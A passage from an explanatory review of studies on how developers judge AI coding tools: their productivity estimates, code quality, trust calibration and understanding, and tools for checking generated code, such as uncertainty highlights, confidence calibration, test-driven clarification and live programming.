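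METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

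Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the measured time saving a lot. Suppose Ana has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 95 minutes and the other two to 20. Across all ten, she saves 20% of her time. If she keeps those two out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. Models have improved a great deal since. In a pilot study reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone in the pilot had AI, so METR didn't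 have to find people willing to work without it, but it also couldn't measure how much faster participants were than by hand.

Developers very probably work faster with current AI tools, but nobody has a good figure for how much faster, and even less is known about whether they have become better at judging the speedup. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR knew of only one study that had collected both estimates and measurements of the same thing from the same people, its own 2025 trial. The gap between the two in that trial, about 40 percentage points, remains the best evidence on how accurate such estimates are, although the tools studied are now out of date.

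Some signs suggest that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, though they may also do different work or have given the earlier result too much weight. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

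Developers may have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Knowing which tasks AI speeds up would help Ana choose what to delegate even if she were wrong about the average speed-up. However, the estimate has all the problems of the trial, and the tasks that developers withheld were often the ones where they expected AI to help most.

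### Faster at what?

Some developers who appear to overestimate their speed-up may be correctly estimating something else. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people would have done before AI, the speed-up on tasks they choose now that they have it, and the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose that without AI, Ana builds two features in a six-hour day. With AI, each feature takes two hours instead of three. She spends the remaining two hours on a dashboard that would have taken her 12 hours without AI. Her team finds the dashboard half as useful as a feature.

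- On her old tasks, she is 6 / 4 = 1.5 times as fast.
- On her new tasks, she is (6 + 12) / 6 = 3 times as fast.
- The value of her day has risen from 2 features to the equivalent of 2.5, or 1.25 times.

In METR's survey, the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the threefold increase in speed. But this ambiguity between speed and value can't explain much of the error in the 2025 trial, because those developers were estimating AI's effect on the same tasks the researchers timed.

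The amount of code is an even worse guide to speed, because developers who judge their speed by it will overestimate how much sooner anyone can use their code. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At Anthropic, staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would mean researchers had more than doubled their total output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

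Developers' reports of the time they save have also fallen. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so they probably didn't become that much less useful. Developers may have become more realistic, begun to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or got used to the tools and stopped comparing their work with how they did it before.

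### Code quality

Developers can also misjudge the code itself. In 2022, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as a warning about developers who trust AI too much.

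In the same year, Vaithilingam and colleagues had 24 people program with Copilot and with ordinary code completion. Copilot did not clearly improve how quickly they finished or how often they succeeded, but 19 of them (79%) preferred it. They said it gave them a useful starting point and saved them from searching online. People can reasonably prefer a tool that makes work more pleasant, but the result shows that preferring a tool is poor evidence that it improves a developer's work.

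Both experiments used early tools of this kind, and current models write much better code. Newer studies include only parts of a comparable test. Bappy and colleagues' security study had no group working without AI. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers how confident they were in judging AI output, but couldn't check whether the code was correct. Repeating Perry and colleagues' test with current agents would require examining the security of code written with and without AI and asking its developers how secure they think it is.

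METR's 2025 trial, by Becker and colleagues, suggests that experienced developers can judge code better than they judge their speed. Their pull requests were of similar quality whether or not they had used AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They knew their projects' standards well, and another person usually reviewed the result. Perry and colleagues' participants were instead solving short exercises in security, where many programmers don't know what to look for. A developer who judges AI code well in her own project could plausibly be overconfident in a security exercise.

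### How trust changes with use

Developers could learn how far to trust a tool by using it. In spring 2025, Shah and colleagues followed 71 advanced computer science students at the University of California, San Diego. About half had never used Copilot. The students attended an 80-minute lecture in which the instructor explained how language models work and showed Copilot succeeding and failing. They then had ten days to use Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

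After the lecture, 49% of the students said their trust in Copilot had increased and 17% said it had decreased. After the project, 39% reported a further increase and 37% a decrease. This split isn't visible in the average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot", which rose on a 1-to-5 scale from 2.96 to 3.08 after the lecture and 3.15 after the project. Neither increase was statistically significant.

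Of the students whose trust in Copilot rose during the project, 57% mentioned its correct code, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned its incorrect code. Each student saw only a small sample of what Copilot could do, and luck, prompting and skill all affected that sample. More than a third of the students said Copilot needed a competent programmer, for example to find the right file or handle cases it had missed.

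The largest change was in students' average agreement that they understood Copilot's behaviour well enough to know what it would do next. It rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture, which included only about 13 minutes of practice with Copilot. The lecture may have improved their understanding, but a short, clear explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. Shah and colleagues didn't ask the students to predict what Copilot would do, so it's unclear whether they got better at it.

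Trusting Copilot more can make a student's expectations more or less accurate. If Copilot was right 70% of the time on this project, a student whose estimate rose from 40% to 60% became more accurate, while one whose estimate rose from 75% to 95% became less accurate. To tell whether students' trust became better calibrated, researchers would need to ask them for such estimates and compare these with how often Copilot was right. It is mildly encouraging that students still disagreed, on average, that they would believe Copilot's output without knowing for certain that it was correct.

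### Understanding

A developer may finish on time with working code and still not understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

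The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That is a difference of 17 percentage points, though the paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was too small to rule out chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors taught the group without AI how Trio works.

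Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate code, then ask questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Ask for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Ask only about concepts and write the code oneself | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Have AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
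| Start with questions, then hand everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Have AI fix or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 programmers in the first three rows had a weighted average score of about 69%, slightly higher than the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%. The loss seems to come almost entirely from people who used the assistant without trying to understand the code.

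But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling from the start, which would explain both the long times and the low scores. Making them ask conceptual questions might not raise their scores to 65%. A fair test would randomly assign people to these ways of working, for instance by having a tool require an explanation before they can keep any code. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so just slowing down doesn't seem to help.

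On average, the programmers with AI rated their learning lower than those without it did, so they at least got the direction right, unlike the developers in METR's trial. Some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. However, they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have shown them these gaps. If Shen and Tamkin had asked before it, they could have seen whether programmers notice such gaps without a test. Ana gets no quiz after an ordinary day's work, so she may discover gaps in her understanding only when her code breaks.

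The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the difference would persist after a month of using Trio. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because developers take less part in the work. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. An agent might also free up time that developers could use to ask questions.

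Confidence may influence how much thought people put into AI output. In 2025, Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. The survey covered many occupations, and because it relied on self-reports, it measured how much critical thinking people believed they had done. People who are sure of their skills may simply like to think of themselves as critical. Shen and Tamkin point out that such surveys may not capture the effects of AI use.

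### Cognitive debt

The software engineering researcher Margaret-Anne Storey has drawn attention to cognitive debt, the gap that builds up when a team produces code faster than its developers come to understand it. If an agent adds 1,000 lines a week to the booking system, and Ana and Ben together understand 700 of them, after ten weeks there will be 3,000 lines that neither can explain. The system may still work well, but they will notice the debt when they need to change the rule for cancelled meetings and don't know what else depends on it.

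One objection is that developers have always relied on code they don't fully understand, and that nobody could build modern software if they had to understand all of it first. Ana has never read the source code of her database, and people who left years ago may have written much of the booking system.

This objection holds for libraries and databases, but those usually come with documentation, maintainers who know the code and many other users who report faults. The agent's double-booking check has none of these, so if Ana doesn't understand it, perhaps nobody does. It also contains her company's own rules, which she is responsible for getting right. A closer comparison is old code whose authors have left, which developers are often afraid to change because nobody understands it.

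A stronger form of the objection is that Ana can ask an AI to explain the code when she needs to change it. If the explanation is reliable, understanding the code in advance may be a waste of her time. The AI can work out what the code does, but it may not be able to work out why Ana's team wanted it that way unless someone wrote the reason down. Ana also needs to know enough to notice when an explanation is wrong. How much cognitive debt matters therefore depends on how good these explanations become and which decisions a team records.

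In the survey of 203 coding-agent users, half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The 26% excludes anyone who was confident but not very confident, and none of the respondents had to show what they understood.

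Researchers could measure cognitive debt by asking developers every few months to predict what changes to their own system would do, and to rate their confidence in each prediction. The developers' accuracy would show how well they understand the system, and comparing it with their confidence would show whether they know what they don't understand.

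## Do uncertainty signals and explanations help developers decide what to trust?

Developers' confidence is an unreliable guide to whether code is correct, so an AI tool might help by marking the parts most likely to be wrong or explaining what each part does.

An uncertainty signal is worth showing only if it varies with the real chance of error. It also has to appear where the developer can act on it, since a score of 70% for a 200-line file won't help her find the faulty line. And it has to save more time than it takes. If a developer spends 30 seconds checking each of five highlights and finds nothing wrong, she has lost two and a half minutes and will probably ignore the sixth.

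### Why a likely token can be wrong

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. These generation probabilities measure how predictable a token is, so a high probability doesn't mean that the code does what the developer wants. They are still tempting to use as a measure of confidence because the model produces them anyway.

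Suppose Ana asks for a function that lists the clashes among a room's bookings, sorted by start time. The code should compare each booking with the next one, so its loop should stop at the second-to-last booking. Most loops over a list run to the end, though, and the model writes one that does. The function will fail when it looks for a booking after the last one. With invented probabilities, and treating each choice as a single token:

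| Choice | What the model wrote | Main alternative | Is it correct? | Highlighted if below 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the results | "clashes" (48%) | "conflicts" (47%) | Yes, either name works | Yes |
| Where the loop stops | Last booking (96%) | Second-to-last booking (3%) | No | No |

The highlight would send Ana to a harmless name and away from the bug.

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) found that these probabilities are a weak guide to which lines of code need fixing. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, solve programming problems, then found minimal fixes for the solutions that failed. Between a random line that needed fixing and a random line that didn't, the second had the higher probability 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 55% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A small extra model trained to predict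 which lines needed fixing raised these figures to 76% and 82%. But when the researchers trained it on other problems and tested it on code from real GitHub projects, the figures were only 66% and 63%.

Averaging uncertainty over a whole program doesn't solve the problem either, because the average dilutes the few uncertain tokens that may decide whether the program works (*Code Is More Than Text*, 2026).

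### Highlighting what programmers are likely to change

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe what was apparently the first experiment to test such highlights with programmers. The 30 participants worked for a large US technology company, and 16 had never used AI code completion. Each had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python exercises, starting from faulty code that OpenAI's Codex model had written. One exercise had no highlights, one highlighted tokens with a low generation probability, and one highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

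To find the likely edits, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to repair the same code. Six of them worked on each exercise, and the tool highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

| Average result | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
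| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Only the likely-edit highlights helped. Participants took about 10% less time with them than with probability highlights (p = 0.003). They also added 38% fewer characters than with no highlights (p = 0.010), but the 7% time saving over that condition fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed and workload could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because participants ran out of time on 44% of exercises with likely-edit highlights and on 70% in each of the other conditions.

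Participants also edited or removed more of the likely-edit tokens when the tool highlighted them (65%) than when it didn't highlight the same tokens (47%). For tokens with a low generation probability, the figures were 26% with highlighting and 23% without.

However, the highlights that worked were close to an answer key, because other people had already fixed the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case. They suggest training a general model on the records companies already collect of how programmers edit suggestions. Such a model would learn only from the errors programmers notice, so it would not learn to highlight a subtle flaw that most people overlook.

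Highlights also can't mark code that isn't there, such as the missing permission check on Ana's profile page. In one exercise, the code failed to handle an unusual input, and the highlights marked only a different error. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted code that still had this gap, as did two of the eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made anyone careless, but several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

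In interviews, participants preferred a few shaded passages to exact percentages, and they wanted to know what might be wrong with each passage. Even the better highlights scored only about neutral for usefulness, partly because people didn't know how to act on them.

### Adding alternatives

Researchers seem to have built on this experiment rather than repeated it. The closest follow-up, *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), describes a code completion tool of the same name. The tool starts from the model's probabilities but uses a second model to estimate how much each alternative token would change the program. It gives little weight to a choice between two variable names and a lot to a choice between two ways of encrypting a password. Developers can open a highlight to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation.

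Eighteen people, 16 of them students, did two security-related tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary completion tool that used the same model. With HiLDe, their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities (an average of 2.7 versus 3.9, p = 0.01). They spent 76 seconds considering a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary tool, but reported a similar workload.

HiLDe combined highlights, alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Some of the benefit came from options that the ordinary tool never offered. The ordinary tool suggested only a weak method of protecting passwords, and every solution written with that tool had this weakness. Anaya González and colleagues also chose tasks on which the model tends to write insecure code. In everyday work, where fewer suggestions contain a serious flaw, an extra 40 seconds on each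 may not be worthwhile.

A list of alternatives can also make its best option seem good enough when it isn't. In a task about restricting access to files, participants often picked a safer alternative from the list, but none of those using HiLDe fixed a second vulnerability that this alternative left in the code.

### What 90% confidence means

A tool could instead show the chance that a whole function or change is correct. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the standard definition of a perfectly calibrated model: for every level of confidence p, the outputs that receive it are correct with frequency p. Researchers usually measure how far a model falls short with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the outputs into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

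ECE = Σ (outputs in group / all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model writes 100 functions for the booking system. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 42 of those work (70%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 22 of those work (55%).

ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

On average, the model's confidence is off by 14 percentage points. But a lower ECE isn't always more useful. Since 64 of the functions work, a model that gave every function a 64% chance of working would have an ECE of zero but no resolution, like Ana with her uniform 70% ratings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the same problem.

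Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested three models on 100 Python tasks that invite security flaws. They counted code as secure only if it worked and withstood a test attack, and 5% to 17% of the code met that standard. Generation probabilities, available for two of the models, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80. When the models were asked to state their confidence instead, the ECE was between 0.25 and 0.48.

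When models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real repositories, 70–83% of their outputs were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 9–17% on the short tasks. Siddiq and colleagues call this "False Trust", but no developers took part, so the figures don't measure how often anyone believed the models.

More recent models had similar trouble when working as agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three such models 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. The researchers then had the same model review each result and estimate the chance that it was correct.

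| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | How often a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column matters most to a developer choosing which changes to inspect, and its values are barely better than chance. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs first reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered the estimates for good and bad results by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, but it can't help developers pick out the failures because it leaves the order of the estimates unchanged.

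Confidence estimates made during a run were no better. They fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The drop was about the same size whether the agent was succeeding or failing, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide when to step in.

Models now succeed more often, which should narrow the gap between estimated and actual success even if the estimates are no better informed. A narrower gap would not show whether newer models can distinguish their successes from their failures, so that needs a new test.

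A well-calibrated tool also doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated developer. If 90% of the functions marked "90%" work, the tool is well calibrated, but Ana may still treat the mark as a guarantee. She can make good use of a badly calibrated tool if she learns that "90%" means about 70% in her project. The same number may affect people differently. O'Brien and colleagues found that less experienced researchers had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while experienced ones had more confidence in themselves. A high score might therefore lead a beginner to dismiss a justified doubt but have no effect on an expert.

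### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that explanations could reduce the monitoring users have to do. To help in this way, an explanation must include something the developer can compare with what she wants. If Ana reads "treats meetings that touch as a clash", she will see the mistake immediately. An explanation like "checks whether two bookings overlap" only repeats her request, and may make her more comfortable with faulty code.

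The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a tool of the same name that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Thirty-two programmers, almost all of them students, did one five-minute image-editing task with Ivie and another with a chat assistant that could explain code. Afterwards they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the unfamiliar command in each task. They got 90.2% right after using Ivie and 65.0% after using the chat assistant. They also answered faster and reported a lower workload with Ivie.

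Both tools used the same model, GPT-3.5, so the advantage probably came from Ivie's short explanations and their position. But Yan and colleagues tested whether people knew what the code did, not whether they could find errors in it. The study also had no group without explanations. Eye tracking showed no clear difference in how long people looked at the generated code.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, directly tested how well programmers detect errors in AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true, such as "the list is sorted", and stops the program if it isn't. Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged whether the assertions correctly described short functions. Some assertions came with an explanation, which could be exact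 or flawed.

Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If judging an assertion correct counts as accepting it, their overreliance rate was 51% and their underreliance rate 26%. Experience made no clear difference.

Explanations, even exact ones, didn't significantly improve these judgements. The most harmful explanations were those that left out one of the assertion's conditions. Participants given these judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% when they had no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact explanations. Participants were also significantly more confident than when they had no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale of 0 to 5). Incomplete explanations seem to have made people feel they understood more than they did.

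These results are compatible with Ivie's, because a developer can learn from an explanation what an unfamiliar command does and still not notice that it is the wrong command. In a follow-up, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, and found that the easier assertions were mostly those the programmers could compare with the description piece by piece. This suggests, though the experiment didn't test it, that an explanation should break the code's behaviour into separate claims that the developer can check against her own requirements.

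### Marking what is at stake

Much of the work on confidence signals has not been tested with programmers. Gros and Devanbu's predictions for each line, Siddiq and colleagues' security estimates and Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding reviews have been scored only against code. Vasconcelos and colleagues' general model of likely edits is still a proposal. Tankelevitch and colleagues' idea of highlighting the lines where the model is least confident has been partly tested, and the results with generation probabilities are evidence against its simplest form.

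All these signals concern the chance of an error, not the harm it would do. Bappy and colleagues note that coding assistants don't indicate that security-critical code is riskier than boilerplate. A tool could vary its presentation by risk, for example by showing routine code plainly but marking code that handles passwords or permissions and listing its assumptions. HiLDe partly does this by giving more weight to choices with serious consequences. Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure AI code. Neither study compared warnings on risky code alone with the same warnings on all code.

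Risk may be easier to estimate than correctness, because a tool can often identify login code from a file's name or the data the file uses. But some risky code looks routine. Ana's profile page only updates names and phone numbers, and a tool that classed it as boilerplate would give her no reason to look for the missing permission check.

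## Do tests, execution and structural views make generated code easier to check?

A highlight or confidence score can show Ana where to look, but she still has to read the code there and decide whether it is right. Other designs give her something easier to judge than code, such as the question "Does a meeting that ends at 10:00 clash with one that starts at 10:00?" She can answer that in two seconds, while it may take her a minute to work out from a comparison sign whether her clash check allows back-to-back meetings.

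With evidence like this, each check takes less effort, so developers can do more of them. But the evidence helps only if it would look different when the code is wrong. Ana learns nothing from a test that passes on both correct and faulty code, even if she can read it quickly.

### Tests that settle what the developer wants

TiCoder, a research tool from 2024, turns an unclear request into questions that the developer can answer. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* sets out how it works:

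1. The developer describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the developer the test that splits the programs most evenly.
5. The developer approves the test, rejects it, or answers that the function isn't meant to handle that input. In one version, she can also supply the right output.
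6. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict her answer. It then asks about another test or returns the remaining programs, along with the tests she approved.

To find the test that splits the programs most evenly, TiCoder counts how many programs pass and how many fail each test, then divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

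Suppose Ana asks for "a function that checks whether two bookings for a room clash", and the model writes ten programs and four tests.

| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 clash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 clash | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 9:00–12:00 and 10:00–11:00 clash | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| A cancelled 9:00–10:00 booking and a new one at the same time clash | 10 | 0 | 0 |

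TiCoder first shows Ana the second test. She rejects it, so TiCoder discards the six programs that treat touching meetings as a clash. Suppose one of the remaining four fails the third test. When Ana approves that test, TiCoder discards that program too, leaving three. She has now settled a question she hadn't thought about when she wrote the request, without reading any code.

All ten programs count cancelled bookings, so the test about cancelled bookings can't separate them. It goes to the bottom of the list, and she may never see it. TiCoder is good at finding questions on which the programs disagree, but it can easily miss a mistake they all share.

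Fifteen programmers, a mix of PhD students and Microsoft staff, tried three versions of the tool on three short Python tasks. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four incorrect ones generated by GPT-3.5. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that none was correct.

| Version | Correct answers | Reported load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all five programs, with no tests | 40% | 45.5 | 5 min 28 s |
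| First approve or reject two tests | 84% | 28.0 | 4 min 44 s |
| First supply the output for two tests | 64% | 29.5 | 4 min 14 s |

The rise to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% wasn't. Participants reported a significantly lower load with both kinds of test, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

Participants probably benefited partly from having less to read, since answering the tests correctly eliminated one or two of the five programs. The researchers also chose tests that would catch some of the faulty programs. Unlike in real work, participants couldn't edit the code or reword the request. The experiment therefore shows what well-chosen tests can do on small problems.

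Developers can also answer the questions wrongly. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves put 3. After a mistake like that, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a question. They also warn that people might have approved a test that wrongly expected 3.

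A second experiment replaced the programmer with a simulated user who always answered correctly. After a single answer, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 82% of 427 short Python problems, up from 67%. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes. Current models also need less help with problems this small.

### Watching the code run

Live programming shows the values inside a program next to its code and updates them whenever the code changes. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps people judge AI suggestions. Eight of their 17 participants used a Python editor with live values. The other nine used the same editor without them, and could run the code and print values themselves. Fifteen participants were students.

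In one task, participants had to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. They were given five AI suggestions, none of them correct. Three of the nine people without live values submitted code that handled ties wrongly. One never ran the code, and the other two tested only one suggestion each. One of these two relied partly on a comment about resolving ties alphabetically, which the code below it didn't do.

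The other task was to calculate statistics from a table with pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Two of the five suggestions were correct, but three people without live values ran out of time before working out which ones. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as underreliance, although running out of time isn't the same as rejecting correct code.

None of the eight people with live values failed in either of these ways. On each task, three of the nine people without them did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.206). Across both tasks, five of those nine failed at least once. Chance would produce that difference less often (p ≈ 0.03), but the comparison combines two very different kinds of failure, and the researchers hadn't planned it.

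The way participants found the fault is more persuasive evidence. Five of the eight participants with live values spotted the problem with ties because they saw two pairs of letters with the same count. Only one person in the other group found it from such values. On the pandas task, people with live values spent less of their time reading suggestions (a median of 14% versus 30%) and reported a lower load. Load didn't differ clearly on the letter task, perhaps because most of the effort there went into repairing the code.

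Live values show only what happens with the inputs someone has chosen. If Ana tries 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30, every value will look right even if the code mishandles back-to-back meetings. The code also has to run on its own, which is easy for a short exercise and harder for a function that depends on the booking database.

### Assumptions that users can edit

Code for data analysis often runs without errors but answers the wrong question. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) uses a task in which a user wants the five highest-rated products by Nivea. The AI leaves out Nivea's sub-brands and doesn't extract the ratings properly, but still produces a tidy list of five products.

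Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two tools that show the AI's assumptions as editable text. One lists all the assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code. The other shows the assumptions and code for one step of the analysis at a time. With either tool, a user can correct a false assumption, such as one about brand names, without having to find it in the code.

Eighteen people with data analysis experience used the two new tools and an ordinary chat, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers chose six tasks that the AI had failed every time when working alone. Participants felt more in control with the new tools than with the chat, and found it easier to correct the AI and verify its work.

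They didn't finish faster or succeed more often. In 31 of the 108 task attempts, participants said they had finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the tool that showed everything at once and 8 times with the step-by-step tool, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher then pointed out the errors, so nearly all the attempts ended in success and the final results are weak evidence of how well participants checked the code. Participants felt that verification was easier, but the experiment didn't show that they were better at it.

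Being able to edit an assumption may still encourage people to question it. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the chat's assumptions, they would "just go with it". But some participants avoided correcting an early assumption because the tools then regenerated everything after it and dropped their later edits.

### A map of what an agent changed

When a coding agent edits six files, Ana may understand each edit without seeing what else it affects. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface of the same name that puts a map of the project beside the chat. The map groups the code into at most eight modules according to what they do, and labelled arrows show how the modules work together. Modules blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. If Ana asked for a new booking rule and saw the invoicing module highlighted,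 she would know to check it first.

In this study from September 2026, 16 developers used the same agent, eight with the map and eight without. They had 15 minutes for each of three tasks on a text-formatting library, and each task built on the one before. Afterwards they answered questions about how the project worked, and they could still read the interface while answering.

| Median result | Map and chat | Chat only |
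|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had requested (0–16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions about how parts relate (0–18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Questions about exact code locations (0–5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4–20) | 17 | 18 |

Both groups scored low on the main measure, understanding of the requested features, with almost no difference between them. People with the map seemed to know more about how the parts fit together and less about where to find the code, but both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The difference in pace is clearer, but Chou and colleagues hadn't specified it in advance and treat it as a result for others to test.

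It is unknown whether the map helps developers catch an agent's mistakes, because all 48 task attempts passed the supplied tests. Participants could paste a task into the chat without thinking much about the project. The map marked affected modules after 19 changes, but participants looked into a marked module after only nine of those changes. All eight participants who had the map admitted they had accepted some changes without really checking them.

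An AI model scored the answers to the questions, and no human scored them independently. Another model drew the map from the code. The map could therefore leave out a connection or put a change in the wrong module, and a developer who trusted it would then look in the wrong place.

### When the same model writes the tests

According to *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code. The AI usually writes the code and the tests together. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, and that checking whether they match the developer's intent adds work.

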